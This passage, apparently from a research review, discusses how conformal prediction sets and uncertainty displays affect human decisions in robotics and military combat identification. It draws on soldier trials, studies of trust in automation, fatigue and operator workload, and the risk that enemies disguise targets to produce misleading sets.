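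None of these comparisons included a robot that asks for help whenever a calibrated confidence score falls below a tested cut-off. Such a robot could also limit its errors, and might ask no more often than one that uses prediction sets. Prediction sets have a clearer advantage once the robot has decided to ask, because a person can answer "plastic bowl or metal bowl?" faster than an open question.

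### Military sensing and combat identification

Engineers have tested conformal sets on images like those a military operator might see, but have not tested them with operators. On aerial images, Pourkamali-Anaraki found that APS and RAPS consistently met a 90% coverage target with one small network, typically with two or three labels per set. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) builds sets of possible outlines for an object in an image. For vehicles, the target was for 90% of the sets to contain at least one outline whose overlap with the true outline was above 0.842, where 1 is a perfect match. Several similar outlines could help a system measure a vehicle, but an operator could not use them to determine whose vehicle it is.

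No published trial appears to have tested conformal prediction sets with military operators. The closest evidence comes from experiments on combat identification, the task of telling enemies from friendly forces and civilians.

In one kind of system, a device on a soldier's rifle sends a signal to a target, and friendly soldiers wear helmet transponders that reply. If no reply comes, the target may be an enemy or a friend with a faulty transponder, so silence is like the prediction set {enemy, friend}. Suppose half of 100 targets are friendly and one transponder in five fails. The system then gets no reply from 50 enemies and 10 friends, so one silent target in six is a friend. A soldier who does not know the failure rate cannot work this out, so researchers have tested whether people rely on such systems more appropriately when they know how reliable the systems are.

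*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021) found that people who were told the false-alarm rate of a target recognition system trusted it more than people who were not, and trusted it equally whether the rate was low or high. The low-rate and high-rate versions had the same overall reliability, so equal trust may have been reasonable. But a label such as "90% coverage" could also raise trust simply because the designer discloses a number.

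*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested two additions to a decision aid that advised participants which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission and was right 75% of the time. Information about how the aid reached its recommendation helped participants judge when to accept it, but information about its confidence did not. Explanations also helped the cardiologists and radiologists described above. Operators may therefore need reasons for each label, which neither sets nor scores provide, more than they need a better measure of uncertainty.

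The United States military already tests systems that offer operators several options. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes an exercise near Las Vegas in which AI helped match aircraft and weapons to targets. Officials praised the results, although some of the options were bad or made no sense. A conformal set might look similar on screen, but its designer would have measured how often it left out the right answer.

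### Soldiers with an uncertain threat display

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested uncertainty displays with 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed the results of 29. The soldiers wore virtual reality headsets and used camouflage to decide whether an approaching figure was a friend or an enemy. The camouflage mixed a friendly and an enemy pattern in varying proportions. The soldiers also watched nearby windows for a civilian.

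Each soldier used three displays. One drew only a box around the figure. The other two added an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, shown either as a bar or as a row of ten dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure approached.

The estimates had little effect on the overall error rate, but they changed which mistakes the soldiers made. With the plain box, soldiers were reluctant to call a figure an enemy, which the researchers attribute to their training to avoid shooting friends. Among distant figures with a pure friendly or enemy pattern, 18% of those that soldiers called enemies with the plain box were actually friendly, compared with 33% with the dots. About 38% of "friend" calls were wrong with either display. The uncertainty ranges for these percentages are wide and overlap, so the true increase in wrong "enemy" calls could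 be much smaller.

Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers relied more on the display when they could not see the target well. The display's estimates were least accurate at long range, so relying on them more there would be sensible only if they were still more accurate than the soldiers' own judgments. The set {friend, enemy} might have preserved the soldiers' caution better than seven filled dots out of ten, because it does not favor either answer. But it would also have left out information that could help when the estimate was good. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

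### Time, workload, costs and deception

The soldiers in this experiment took 3.3 seconds on average to respond. Soldiers in an earlier version took 15.7 seconds, so the researchers added points and other game features to speed up responses. At the faster pace, an operator could still read a set with one label but might not have time to weigh four. Cardiologists benefited from sets on complex cases, but those cases tend to produce the longest sets, so the benefit may not appear under this time pressure.

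*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) studied people looking for undersea threats, with and without a system that pointed out possible targets. The system did not improve detection or classification at times of day when participants were alert, but detection with the system did not get worse as they tired. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator who is wrongly sure of an identification may pay little attention to the other labels in a prediction set.

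Some military mistakes are also much more harmful than others, and people take some account of this without being told to. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants identified simulated targets and then received a robot's opinion, which was random. The robot's opinion lowered their accuracy by about 20%, but they were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. A display that lists "civilian" and "enemy" as equals might support or weaken this caution, depending on what people thought before seeing it.

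Military identification differs from medicine mainly because an enemy may use deception, such as wearing a friendly uniform or flying a drone that resembles a bird. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) lists four problems that an identification system must handle: imprecise evidence, doubt about which object the evidence belongs to, conflict between sources, and targets that are not on the list of known identities. A longer prediction set may express imprecise evidence, but it can't show that radar and camera disagree or include an identity that the designer left out. The article argues that a system must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its users, which would require other signals in addition to the set.

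Deception could also make singletons, the sets that helped members of the public most, harmful to operators. An enemy who knows that operators quickly dismiss {bird} has a strong reason to build a drone that produces that set. A trial without deliberately disguised objects would therefore overstate how much singletons help operators who face such an enemy.
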